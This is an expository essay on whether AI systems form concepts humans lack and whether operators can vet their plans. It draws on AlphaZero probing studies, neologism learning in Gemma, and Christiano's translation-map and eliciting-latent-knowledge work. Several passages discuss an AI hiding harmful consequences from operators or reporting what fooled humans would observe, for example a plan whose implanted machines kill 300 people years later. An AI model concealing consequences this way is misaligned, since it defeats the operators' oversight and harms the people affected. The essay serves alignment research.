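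The theorem is therefore much more useful when Alice is the operator and Bob is the AI than when the roles are reversed. If the operator's concept is natural, as the temperature of a room is, and the AI's latents explain the relevant observations, those latents determine the temperature. The answer to the operator's question about whether the house will be cool is then somewhere in the AI's world-model.

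Now suppose Alice is the AI and Bob is the operator. The theorem guarantees that the AI's new concept is a function of the operator's latents only if those latents already explain the whole connection between the observations. In that case, the operator was hardly missing anything. The theorem therefore gives good reason to hope that we can find human concepts inside an AI, but little reason to hope that we can explain an AI's new concepts to people.

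Even in the favourable direction, somebody has to find the function. If Bob's latent were a list of the position and speed of every molecule in the room, it would determine the temperature, but a person reading the list would not see a temperature in it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the agents would still have to work out which words go with which latents. For an AI, this means building a translation map, a rule that turns a state of its world-model into a state of the human one.

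### Concepts beyond the human level

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, guessed in his Alignment Newsletter that AI systems would become easier to interpret as they started to use human concepts. He thought that sufficiently intelligent systems would probably go on to find better concepts that are alien to people, but that a system ten times as intelligent as a person would probably still use concepts people can understand. He thought people should let systems at that level oversee any that are much stronger.

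Shah had explained his reasons in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019). A network with a narrow task can do well using features that would be useless elsewhere. His example was an image classifier with a detector for "lemon tennis balls". A network that has to predict many kinds of things needs features that are widely useful, and he expected these to include objects, causes, three-dimensional space, and perhaps wanting and deceiving. When an interviewer asked why AIs would not move past human concepts to better ones, Shah said they eventually would, but would learn the human ones first. He agreed that this was an intuition.

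The intuition seems to assume that concepts fall on a single scale from worse to better, with human concepts somewhere in the middle. If concepts can differ in many ways at once, an AI might reach human ability with concepts that are as useful as people's but different. It would not take many such concepts to cause trouble, because an operator who understands two thirds of the concepts in a plan may still be unable to tell whether the plan is safe.

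Chris Olah, who studies the internals of neural networks, had a similar view. Evan Hubinger's *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019) describes a graph Olah used to show how interpretability changes as models grow more powerful. The curve starts high because people can read the coefficients of a very simple model, such as a linear regression. It falls for somewhat stronger models, which cannot fully express the concepts they need and rely on confused ones, and then rises again. Olah had found that InceptionV1, an image classifier, was easier to interpret than AlexNet, an older and weaker one. He expected the rise to continue until about human level, where models would start moving to concepts that are "still crisp but now quite alien". Hubinger wrote the post after a long exchange with Olah but warned that it was his own interpretation of Olah's views.

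Shah's agreement with Olah is not fully independent support. Shah had not seen Olah's picture when he gave his interview, but he drew on Olah's research on image classifiers in it. Both were extending a trend from networks that fell far short of people at most things, and in 2019 the part of the curve beyond human level was a guess.

Hubinger thinks the curve may fall at the end only because the human reviewer is unaided. He finds it plausible that with an "amplified overseer", roughly a person who reviews with help from AI systems, interpretability would keep rising or at least level off somewhere high. AI assistance would clearly help an operator who is short of time, since assistants could inspect millions of neurons that no person would ever reach. It would help less when the operator lacks a concept, because an assistant would still have to explain that concept, and the operator would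 then be relying on the assistant's explanation instead of the first AI's.

How alien an AI's concepts become may also depend on the subject. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* argues that concepts of ordinary perceptible things are unlikely to drift far once an AI has learned them, because there may be no better way to tell whether something is a dog than by the features people already use. The concepts of physics and mathematics are much more likely to change. People have replaced the ancient Greeks' fundamental physics but have largely kept their idea of a dog. The essay also predicts that AIs will make up many concepts for their own purposes, as people came up with "pawn" when they invented chess.

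If that is right, the tenth-century reader could follow part of the plan for the air conditioner. The reader and the designer both know what a cool room is and what it means for the people in it to be alive and well. The reader lacks only the concepts that explain how the machine works.

### Davidson and the limits of translation

The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) that the idea of a wholly alien set of concepts makes no sense. He was writing about people, and arguing against the view that different cultures or periods might organise experience so differently that nobody could translate between them. He associated having a conceptual scheme with having a language, so he asked whether there could be a language that nobody could translate into ours.

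To show that a creature's noises are speech, an observer has to work out some of what the creature believes and what it is talking about, and doing so already begins a translation. So if no translation can begin, nothing shows that the noises are a language.

Davidson thought that we cannot make sense of a language's sentences being true without translating them. To say when the German sentence "Schnee ist weiss" is true, an English speaker has to say that it is true if snow is white, which translates it. A defender of untranslatable languages might appeal to evidence instead of truth, and say that a conceptual scheme is something that fits the evidence. But Davidson held that fitting all the evidence amounts to being true, so this defense also depends on translation.

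Davidson treated partial failures of translation separately. An interpreter has to assume that speakers are right about most things, or there would be no way to match their words to anything. In his example, a ketch sails past and a companion admires the "yawl". Ketches and yawls are both two-masted sailing boats, but they differ in where the smaller mast stands. The companion either misjudged the mast's position or uses "yawl" for what other people call a ketch. If the companion has good eyesight and a clear view, the second explanation is more likely. But there is no sharp line between having different concepts and having different beliefs, so Davidson concluded that even when translation only partly fails, nobody could say clearly that two conceptual schemes differ.

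If his argument works, nobody could have grounds for saying that an AI has concepts when nothing in its thinking can be matched with anything in ours. This doesn't help an operator much, because the AI's plan might still work, or kill people, whether or not the patterns inside it count as concepts. In any case, an AI that writes fluent English shares a huge number of concepts with its readers, but vetting can still fail if the readers lack one concept needed to judge an important step.

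Davidson's argument gives some grounds for optimism about partial failures. Agreement about most things allows an interpreter to find where the disagreement lies. To explain refrigerants, a patient teacher could start from bellows and wet skin. But the argument doesn't limit how long this would take or show that every learner would succeed.

Thomas Nagel argued for the last point in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He noted that some people have a permanent mental age of nine and could never understand general relativity. If they were the only people who existed, a philosopher among them who followed Davidson might wrongly conclude that there was nothing beyond what they could conceive.

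In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (2024), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever say it is highly plausible that sophisticated AI systems have some alien content, meaning content that people do not or cannot express. They think the meaning of a system's internal states depends partly on how the system came to have them. One of their examples is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. It learned from an enormous number of games and has never done anything else, so there is little reason to expect its states to stand for exactly what a human player's words do.

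The two positions differ on whether something can have a meaning that nobody could interpret. Davidson holds that having a meaning partly consists in being open to interpretation. Cappelen and Dever allow that a meaning can exist whether or not anyone can find it. An operator can leave this question open in most practical cases. Davidson might say the tenth-century reader lacks beliefs about pressure, and others might say the reader lacks a concept, but either way the reader must learn the same things before approving the machine.

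### Coining new words

One way to learn concepts that have no name is to give them one. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argue that people should create new words (neologisms) for such concepts and train these words into a language model.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim treat understanding an AI as a problem of communication, because they start from the premise that people and machines have different concepts. If so, a person who describes a machine's concept with the nearest existing word will get it at least slightly wrong, and may not notice. Their proposal is to coin new words, some for machine concepts that people need to learn and others for human concepts that people want to teach the machine. A good new word has to be general enough to use in many situations but specific enough to convey something precise. The paper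 includes a small demonstration, but the argument can be judged without it.

The proposal has precedent in science, where researchers often coin words for new concepts. It also fits the theory of natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn new words from a few examples, so they must have picked out most of the likely meanings before they hear the word. People may be able to learn names for AIs' unfamiliar concepts nearly as easily if those concepts are mostly like snow, but if they are more like the fragile features in adversarial examples, a person could see a thousand instances and still not know what they have in common.

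Naming something also doesn't explain it. If somebody tells the tenth-century reader that the fluid in the pipes is called a refrigerant, the name helps the reader ask questions about the fluid but gives no reason to expect it to cool the house. To learn what the word means, the reader needs examples of refrigerants at work. If the AI that proposed the plan supplies those examples, it could leave out any in which a pipe leaks.

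## Whether AI systems use concepts people lack

The proposal to coin new words assumes that AI systems already have concepts that people lack. Outperforming people doesn't prove this. Deep Blue won mainly by calculating faster than any person, and its knowledge of chess came from human experts. When an AI knows something that its operator doesn't, the operator might lack a fact, a concept that people could learn, or a concept that no human mind can form. Most of the relevant experiments study chess programs, language models and networks that read medical images.

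### Human concepts in AlphaZero

To find out whether a network represents a concept, researchers usually train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the network's internal representations whether the concept is present. Suppose they want to know whether a chess program represents check, an attack on the king. They collect thousands of positions and label each one "check" or "no check". They then run the program on each position and record the numbers from one layer, which is one of the stages in which the network processes its input. The probe learns a weight for each number and predicts the label from the weighted sum. Training the probe does not change the network. If the predictions are accurate on new positions, that layer contains information about check in a form that is easy to read.

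In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) probed a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. In a 2021 draft, McGrath and colleagues noted that earlier researchers had found human concepts in image classifiers and language models, but that those networks had learned from human pictures, labels and writing. The concepts might have been there only because people had put them into the training data, which can't explain any human concepts found in AlphaZero.

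Many of the concepts the researchers looked for came from Stockfish, a conventional chess engine whose programmers had turned ideas such as king safety into formulas. Others were simpler, such as whether a player still has both bishops. They trained each probe on at least 50,000 positions. As a check, they trained the same probes on the raw board and on an untrained copy of the network. These check probes usually did badly, so the trained network must have been computing the concepts.

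Researchers could read many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's network with high though imperfect accuracy. The program also learned piece values similar to those people use. This counts somewhat against Yudkowsky's view that an AI's thoughts are very likely alien, because AlphaZero was not trained to imitate people and still developed something like the concept of king safety.

The match with human concepts was incomplete, though. Probe accuracy typically rose through the first half of AlphaZero's layers and then levelled off or fell. Stockfish's measure of threats became easier to read from the network as AlphaZero improved, and then harder. McGrath and colleagues also split the network's activity into recurring patterns without human labels, but could not explain most of those in the later layers. They thought those layers were either choosing a move or computing something outside their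 list of concepts.

A successful probe also doesn't show that the network uses the concept. One Stockfish concept, imbalance, was readable in AlphaZero's early layers but contributed almost nothing to its estimate of who was winning.

### Teaching four grandmasters

Probes can find only concepts researchers already know to look for. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to find concepts that AlphaZero has and people don't. They assumed that a concept corresponds to a set of weights on the numbers in one layer, much like a probe's weights. They had no labels to learn the weights from, so they used AlphaZero's own preferences.

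AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring a tree of possible continuations. Each position therefore supplies one line of play that it preferred and others that it rejected. Schut and colleagues looked for weights *v* that score the preferred line at least as high as a rejected one after every move:

*v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ for every *t* up to *T*

Here *z*⁺ₜ is the layer's numbers after *t* moves of the preferred line, *z*⁻ₜ is the same for the rejected line, and *T* is the length of the line. The method favours solutions in which most weights are zero, to leave out anything irrelevant. If AlphaZero's plan works by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality is reversed.

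To find ideas that AlphaZero had learned late in training, the positions were taken from games in which two versions of the program, one slightly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. Many of the candidates would still be familiar ideas or apply to only one position, so two filters were used to remove them.

One filter tested whether each candidate concept could be taught. The researchers collected positions in which the concept seemed to drive AlphaZero's choice of move. They then took an earlier version of AlphaZero that picked the final version's move in fewer than 20 per cent of these positions, trained it on some of them and tested it on the rest. If the concept was useful, training on its positions should help the earlier version more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

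The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran AlphaZero on positions from its own games and from grandmasters' games, and recorded the patterns in its layers. They kept a concept only if the patterns from AlphaZero's games could reproduce it more accurately than the patterns from human games. This removed 27.1 per cent of the concepts that had passed the first filter, leaving fewer than 2 per cent of the original candidates. "Novel" here means that a concept doesn't show up well in the games people play, so someone may still have thought of it.

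Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn some of the surviving concepts. Each received a different set of three or four. They first attempted four puzzles per concept without help, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle illustrated. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

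| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

All four improved, and their combined score rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Scores rose on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle the grandmaster wanted to develop a bishop to a sensible square. AlphaZero first put the bishop on a different square, where Black could chase it away by advancing a pawn, and then moved it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour looks like a waste of time, but the pawn's advance leaves Black's king vulnerable, so White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop a few moves later and still stand better. If the pawn had not advanced, the same sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster who studied this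 concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards. He or she called one of the ideas useful but "not natural".

The study's lack of a control group matters more than its small size. After the student network trained on the puzzles for one concept, it also got better at random positions from AlphaZero's games. The grandmasters may likewise have learned that strange moves are often right in this experiment, rather than learning the particular concepts. Schut and colleagues accept that this is possible, but they think world champions are less prone to it because they already search for moves that aren't obvious. A second group of equally strong players who studied random AlphaZero games could have settled the question, but few players are that strong.

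The method also produces no verbal definition of a concept, only a set of weights and a collection of puzzles that fit them. Schut and colleagues tried to describe the bishop concept as the use of tactics against an opponent's weaknesses for long-term ends, but warned that their description might not capture it. They also said it wasn't clear what the concept's puzzles had in common. Without a definition, nobody can easily check whether a player has learned AlphaZero's concept or a different one that produces some of the same moves.

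The best reading is that people lacked a concept and could partly learn it from examples. A more modest reading is that they lacked facts. Every element of AlphaZero's plan was familiar, including the provoked weakness and the sacrifice. Players may only have needed to learn that these elements work together in positions where nobody would normally try them. Schut and colleagues similarly suggest that people have stronger prior views than AlphaZero about which ideas are relevant in a position.

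The study gives no evidence of a concept that people can't form, but its method would probably miss one. The filters keep concepts that a weaker network can learn from a small set of examples, and such concepts are likely to be easier for people too. The teachability filter removed 97.6 per cent of concepts, but that figure doesn't measure how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is beyond people, because the filter also removed useless concepts. A grandmaster who fails to learn a concept from four puzzles may simply have needed better teaching.

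The grandmasters became better at predicting AlphaZero's moves, which is a good way to improve at chess because AlphaZero wins. An operator would need more than this to judge an AI's plans, because someone who had only learned to predict them would approve the bad plans along with the good ones.

### What a failed probe means

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) drew a bolder conclusion from probes in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*. They studied a transformer, the type of network used in chatbots, that plays at grandmaster level without searching through future moves, and probed it for six human concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts (squares from which a knight is hard to dislodge). Their best probes were right about 80 to 85 per cent of the time in the early layers, but usually only 50 to 65 per cent by layer 15 of 18. Guessing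 would be right 50 per cent of the time if half the positions contained the concept. They conclude that the deeper layers "drift toward alien representations" even though those layers are responsible for its strong play.

The drop is real, but it has more ordinary explanations. One is that the network may no longer need a concept it has already used, just as someone who has decided to take an umbrella no longer needs to remember the forecast. A layer near the end of a chess network has to produce a move rather than describe the board. McGrath and colleagues had suggested the same explanation for AlphaZero.

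The concept may also be present in a form that the probe can't detect. A simple probe adds up weighted numbers, so it will miss information that depends on how the numbers combine. Lomasov and colleagues tried a more flexible probe, a small neural network that took in a whole layer at once, but it did worse than the simple ones almost everywhere. It had more information to work with, so it probably did worse because it had too few examples. The examples came from a set of 1,500 labelled standard chess positions, a small fraction of the number McGrath and colleagues used for a single concept.

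High accuracy in the early layers is also weaker evidence of human-like thinking than it seems, because those layers are close to the raw board, and some of the concepts, such as the advance of the pawns on one side, can be read almost directly from it.

Lomasov and colleagues also tested the probes on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces behind the pawns so that memorised openings are useless. The network plays Chess960 at closer to amateur level. Probes trained on standard chess scored 1 to 12 percentage points lower on 240 Chess960 positions that strong players had chosen and labelled. The paper's summary gives a drop of 10 to 20 per cent, which only some of its figures support. Lomasov and colleagues take the drop to mean that the network had memorised patterns rather than grasped the concepts. If they are right, this is the reverse of the operator's problem, because the network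 lacks a concept that people have.

A failed probe shows only that one method could not find one human concept in one place, so it doesn't identify any of the gaps. The fall in accuracy also doesn't confirm Olah's guess that networks above human level turn to alien concepts, because it was measured across the layers of a single network rather than between weaker and stronger networks. A convincing case would need positive evidence, such as a pattern in the late layers that influences the network's play and that no combination of human concepts predicts. Schut and colleagues came closer to providing such evidence because they started from AlphaZero's preferences.

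### "Give me a lack answer"

An AI's plan in plain English can still mislead its reader if the model uses an ordinary word in a way people don't. An experiment with Gemma-3-4B, a small Google language model, produced an odd case of this.

The researchers added a made-up word to the model's vocabulary. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and they adjusted only the new word's embedding. Each training example was a request that ended by using the new word to describe the kind of answer wanted, followed by a terse one-sentence reply. After training, the model reliably gave such replies when a request included the word.

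They then asked Gemma for synonyms of the new word. One was "lack", according to the blog post *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*. The researchers had hoped for something like "short" or "concise" and thought this was a failure until they tried it. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe and added "Give me a lack answer", Gemma replied with a list of three ingredients and the word "Repeat". Asking for a single-sentence answer, which is how people would describe the training examples, did not produce the same terse tone. Using "lack" this way also worked to some extent on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger Google model. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms because they work as synonyms for the model but seem wrong to people.

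Putting "lack" back into a request was an example of a test called plug-in evaluation. Researchers have the model generate an English explanation of the new word, then replace the word with that explanation and check whether the model behaves the same way. If it does, the explanation captures the word's effect on the model. This is a much better test than asking whether an explanation sounds right, because "lack" sounds wrong but passes, and it does better than "single-sentence", which sounds right.

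Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, extended the method from synonyms to longer descriptions. They gave models questionnaires about a new word, with questions such as what kinds of response it describes or how to plan one. Gemini then summarised the answers, and the researchers used plug-in evaluation on the summaries. For a word trained on incorrect answers, the summary was that the word makes the model answer incorrectly. The researchers had started that word's embedding from the one for "single", so the model could not have got this meaning from the starting point and was instead describing in English a pattern in its training examples.

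For some words, some of the questions produced no useful description. One of Gemma's replies about the incorrect-answer word described missing words and random characters, which sounds more like a broken answer than a wrong one. The researchers also say they don't yet know under what conditions a model can describe what it has learned.

The new words combined like ordinary ones. Hewitt and colleagues trained separate words for answers that were short, numerical or "likely", then asked for two or three of these qualities at once. Using the new words worked better than putting examples in the request, especially when the combination included "likely", the most complex quality.

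People understand the clipped, telegraphic answers that the word "lack" gets from Gemma, so the word is weak evidence of an alien concept. They didn't know it would have this effect, but they could state that fact as soon as they had seen it. "Single-sentence" was also a poor description to compare with "lack", and "reply like a telegram" might have worked just as well. Short answers and wrong answers are both human concepts, so these experiments mainly show that a model can describe familiar concepts that it has learned under an unfamiliar name.

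Plug-in evaluation would help less with a concept that people really don't have, because it tests whether a description works on the model, not whether a person understands it. The word "lack" passes the test, but a human reader learns nothing from it. An operator who received a long description of an alien concept might find that it steered the model perfectly and still not know what the concept was.

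The result does add a worry for vetting. The tenth-century reader of the air conditioner blueprint at least knows that the drawing makes no sense. An operator who reads "lack" in a plan has no reason to question it, because the word is familiar and may even fit the sentence. Models can misread people's words too. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) reports a 2024 finding by Zheng and colleagues that replacing one word with a newly coined near-synonym almost halved machine translation quality on average.

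### Reading sex from the retina

In 2018 Poplin and colleagues reported that a neural network could tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Ophthalmologists routinely look at these photographs but had not known this was possible. The network had an AUC of 0.97, which means that, given a random photograph from a man and one from a woman, it would rate the man's as more likely to be male 97 per cent of the time. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

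Two years later Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, noted that nobody had yet replicated the result. Others soon came close to it. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, trained a network on photographs from UK Biobank, a large medical database. *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*, a review, gives the network's AUC as 0.93 and its accuracy as 86.5 per cent, falling to 78.6 per cent on photographs from elsewhere. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, used a more varied group of patients and got an AUC of 0.80. The networks clearly detect some difference between the sexes, but some of the features they use may be specific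 to the photographs they were trained on.

Finding out which features the networks use has been harder. Korot and colleagues found that their network relied heavily on the area around the fovea, the small pit that gives the sharpest vision, whereas Munk and colleagues found that the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, was important. Knowing which region a network relies on also doesn't tell a doctor what to look for there.

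Dieck and colleagues were responding to a paper by Yamashita and colleagues on features of the photographs that people could use to determine sex. Finding such features would let doctors learn at least part of what the network can do. This could be tested the way it was with the grandmasters, by measuring how well doctors do, teaching them the features, and measuring again on new photographs. Until doctors pass that test, a list of features shows only that sex differences exist in the retina, not that people can see them. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, published in 2025, still describes sex as something ophthalmologists can't detect above chance. It mainly used a trained network to investigate how diabetic eye disease might differ between men and women.

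People understand the category the network predicts, but not the evidence it uses. If the network relies on things doctors already measure, such as the position of blood vessels, doctors only need to learn that these differ between the sexes. If it relies on a shape or texture that has no name, doctors lack a concept. The feature could also be too faint for the human eye, in which case instruments would help more than teaching. The evidence doesn't yet show which of these explanations is right.

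Doctors can confirm that the network works by checking its answers against patients' records, but an operator judging an AI's new plan has no such records to check it against.

### Whether networks converge

The chess and retinal results concern single systems, but Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that networks in general become more alike as they improve. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's idea of a true reality behind appearances. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) summarises it as the claim that, as models grow and improve, their representations approach a single ideal one that reflects the statistical structure of the world. This should hold even for a model given only pictures and another given only text. The hypothesis resembles the natural abstraction hypothesis, but Huh and colleagues based theirs on measurements of real networks.

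Comparing two networks is awkward because their numbers have no common meaning. The number in position 40 of one has nothing to do with the number in position 40 of the other. Researchers can instead compare which things each network treats as similar. They give both networks the same items, such as photographs to one and matching captions to the other. For each item *i*, they find the *k* items that each network places nearest to it, and calculate how many of these neighbours the networks share:

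overlap = average over *i* of |*N*_A(*i*) ∩ *N*_B(*i*)| / *k*

*N*_A(*i*) and *N*_B(*i*) are the sets of neighbours in the first and second networks. If *k* is 10 and the networks agree on three of the nearest neighbours of a photograph of a dog, that photograph scores 0.3. Huh and colleagues found that better models overlap more. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence already overwhelming and includes comparisons with the human brain, but adds that researchers don't agree on what the networks are converging to.

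In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger and colleagues challenged the measurements by showing that large models can get high similarity scores for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. For example, researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks give 144 pairs, while two 48-layer networks give 2,304, so larger networks have more chances to get a high score by chance. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that they no longer corresponded between the networks, then calculated how similar the networks looked by chance.

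*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that the correction largely removed the trend from measures that compare the whole arrangement of items, but the trend in shared neighbours survived. As models grew larger, they increasingly placed the same items close together, but the distances between items did not become more alike. Gröger and colleagues called this the Aristotelian view. However, the correction itself may be at fault. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) showed in *From Plato to Aristotle* that applying it to the best match over all layers can make the broader trend disappear, so they consider the question of global convergence open.

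*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) questions where the similarity between language models comes from. It compared models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters using CKA, a measure that equals 1 when two networks arrange all the items in the same way. Untrained models scored 0.864 and trained ones 0.612, so training had made the models less alike by this measure, and much of their similarity came from having the same basic design. The remaining similarity was concentrated in the stages where models take in their input, before they reach a decision, and was strongest on hard problems where their reasoning failed. Gröger and colleagues found CKA unreliable across model sizes, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

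*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that part of the apparent agreement may be spurious correlation, and recommends studying how networks use their representations in particular tasks. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that nobody can assess the hypothesis until its supporters specify what counts as the same representation. A loose enough standard makes agreement almost automatic. For example, if two networks each describe 1,000 items using 4,000 numbers per item, some set of weights will usually convert one network's numbers into the other's exactly, whatever the networks have learned. If the standard is too strict, networks of different designs could hardly ever meet it.

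Shared neighbours are still fairly good evidence that networks group ordinary things in similar ways. But most of these networks learned from photographs people took and text people wrote, so the similarity may come as much from those human choices as from the world itself. AlphaZero had no such data, and McGrath and colleagues found that separate training runs did not always lead to the same play. They trained it four times and compared the replies to the Ruy Lopez, a common opening. Two of the resulting programs gave one defence a probability of about 90 per cent, and the other two favoured a different defence just as strongly. Experts consider the defences equally good, so the programs could differ here and still play well.

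Convergence is also weak evidence about which gap an operator will face. An overlap score is an average over many items, so it can be high even when two networks, or a network and a person, differ on the one concept a plan depends on. If *Convergence Without Understanding* is right that models agree more about their inputs than about how to reason from them, an operator may recognise everything a plan mentions and still not see why the steps should work.

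## Judging a plan by consequences people understand

An operator who can't understand why a plan's steps should work may still be able to judge its results, just as the tenth-century reader can judge whether a house is cool. An AI that can predict what a plan will do could describe only the results, in words the operator knows.

In 2021 Paul Christiano worked out what it would take for an AI to report a plan's consequences in terms people understand, and how that might fail. He had expected missing concepts to be a severe problem but came to think they probably weren't. He worried more that an AI would learn to describe the results as people would see them, even when those people had been fooled.

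### The translation map

Christiano gives each world-model four parts. *S* is the set of possible histories of the world. One history might list some solid objects and how they move. *P* gives each history a probability, which is higher for histories with the fish in the ocean than for histories with the fish on the road. Ω is the set of possible observations, such as videos, and *O* is the rule for what someone would observe in each history. The AI has its own histories *S*′, probabilities *P*′ and rule *O*′. It shares only Ω with people, because both can watch the same videos.

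The AI's histories may contain different things from the human ones. A person thinks of a bag as holding a certain number of objects, while the AI may track small parts that drift between being separate and being pieces of a whole. It may also classify plants in a way that has no category for trees. To tell someone how many trees are in the garden, it needs a translation map:

*c*: *S*′ → *S*

The map turns a history in the AI's terms into one in human terms, for example by grouping parts into objects. The AI can then answer a question *q* in three steps. It starts from an observation ω and works out which of its own histories could have produced ω, and how likely each one is. It translates those histories with *c*. Then it answers the question from the translated histories, using the ordinary meanings of the words:

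intended answer = Answer(*q*, *c*(*P*′(*s*′ | *O*′(*s*′) = ω)))

Christiano assumes that a suitable map exists, which is easier to believe for concepts that are natural latents, such as temperature.

Even a perfect map from the AI's world-model to the human one discards whatever the human one can't represent. Suppose only the AI's world-model includes bacteria. The map turns a history full of bacteria into one in which Alice is sick, and loses all the information about which bacteria live where. To people who have only the translated history, sickness will come and go unpredictably, although the AI could have predicted much of it.

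Christiano's more extreme example is a plan that builds tiny machines of a kind nobody has imagined. If people also had no concept for what the machines do to a body, Alice's cough would look like random noise. In practice, people are flexible enough to at least think that something strange is making Alice cough.

### Two plans for a town

An invented example shows what the map can hide. An operator must choose between two plans for a town of 1,000 people. For each person and each year, the AI's world-model records whether the person is alive, whether they cough, and whether they carry a tiny machine. The human world-model has only the first two. Plan A implants no machines, and plan B implants one in each of 300 people. In year one, the same 50 people cough under either plan. In year ten, the machines stop the hearts of everyone who carries one. For simplicity, nobody dies of anything else.

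| | Plan A | Plan B | In human terms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with machines, year one | 0 | 300 | No |
| People coughing, year one | 50 | 50 | Yes |
| People alive, year one | 1,000 | 1,000 | Yes |
| People alive, year ten | 1,000 | 700 | Yes |

After translation, year one is the same under both plans. If *c*(A) = *c*(B), then Answer(*q*, *c*(A)) = Answer(*q*, *c*(B)) for every question *q*. The operator could ask about each of the 1,000 people by name, and an honest AI would give the same answers for both plans.

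The operator can tell the plans apart by asking only how many people will be alive in year ten. The answer is 1,000 under plan A and 700 under plan B, so the operator can reject plan B without learning what a tiny machine is.

This works only if the AI forecasts each plan's consequences before translating them into terms the operator understands. For nine years, the plans differ only in something the operator has no concept for. If the AI translated its description of year one and left the forecasting to the operator, both plans would have the same description, and the operator would expect 1,000 survivors from each.

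The example illustrates Christiano's main reply to the worry about missing concepts, which is that incomprehensible events matter only through consequences people understand. Many people had made this point to him over the years before he agreed with it. He still wasn't confident, and claimed only that missing concepts are probably not a problem unless something else goes wrong first.

The reply depends on how far ahead the AI forecasts. If its forecasts stop at year five, its answers to every question the operator can ask will be the same for both plans. Christiano considered a similar case, in which the AI looks a few weeks ahead but people would take decades to realise they were unhappy with the result. He argued that an AI that uses tiny machines to cause trouble, or that could prevent the trouble, must be reasoning in some way about the machines' long-term effects. Operators would need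 an honest account of that reasoning, and they could follow its conclusions because these would be about things like who lives and who dies.

The reasoning might also happen outside the AI, in computers built from the tiny machines. Christiano answers that the AI must then either understand in general terms why those computers will have the effects they do or simulate them in detail. Either way, it has knowledge it could translate. He accepts that getting it to translate honestly may be hard, but thinks missing concepts would no longer be the cause.

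This is a good answer for intended harm, but it doesn't cover accidents. People had used CFC refrigerants for some forty years when the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that the gases could destroy the ozone layer. The consequences, such as more skin cancer, were easy to understand, but nobody had predicted them. An AI might likewise propose plan B for a good reason and know no more than the operator about year ten. Even the best possible map would not reveal the deaths, because the AI's world-model would not contain them. Christiano could fairly call this an ordinary mistake that has little to do with concepts, but the operator would still have approved plan B. The operator should therefore ask how far the AI's forecast extends as well as what it predicts.

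### Keeping control until people know more

In the strategy Christiano has in mind, people keep themselves safe and make sure they can deliberate well. Their AI otherwise keeps as many options open as it can and eventually does what they decide. Operators don't have to judge the whole future, which no forecast covers. If their deliberation goes well, they will in time learn about the tiny machines and everything else in the AI's world-model, and can then judge whether they were really in control.

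Christiano imagines tiny machines that interfere with people's deliberation. The machines slightly bias brain events that people had assumed were random, so that people end up choosing to make as many paperclips as possible. Nobody would understand how the machines did it. But people understand paperclips, and they can understand the claim that a long series of apparently random events all leaned towards making more of them. An AI that knows about the bias could report it without explaining the mechanism.

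In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, published by the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) use a pair of questions to show how much an AI's report has to include. Alice asks Bob for a random number between 1 and 10, and he says 7 because tiny machines influenced one of his neurons. Christiano and his coauthors would accept "chance" as the AI's explanation, since nobody expects a better explanation of a random choice. Then Alice asks for the capital of France, and Bob says Paris. People assume that he learned this at school, but if a machine has replaced that part of his brain and is producing the answer, that explanation would be plainly false. The AI doesn't have to describe the machine, but it must not give the ordinary explanation when that explanation is wrong.

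They also sketch how people could use such answers to choose among an AI's plans. Each person judges only roughly the next 24 hours. They compare the versions of tomorrow that the AI is considering and pick the person they would most trust to make the next judgement, *H*₁. This is usually themselves a day later, in a version of tomorrow where they are fed and safe. *H*₁ then picks *H*₂, and so on. Someone far along the chain, who may understand much more than anyone does today, finally judges the AI's action. None of these people exist yet, so the AI has to predict what each would say.

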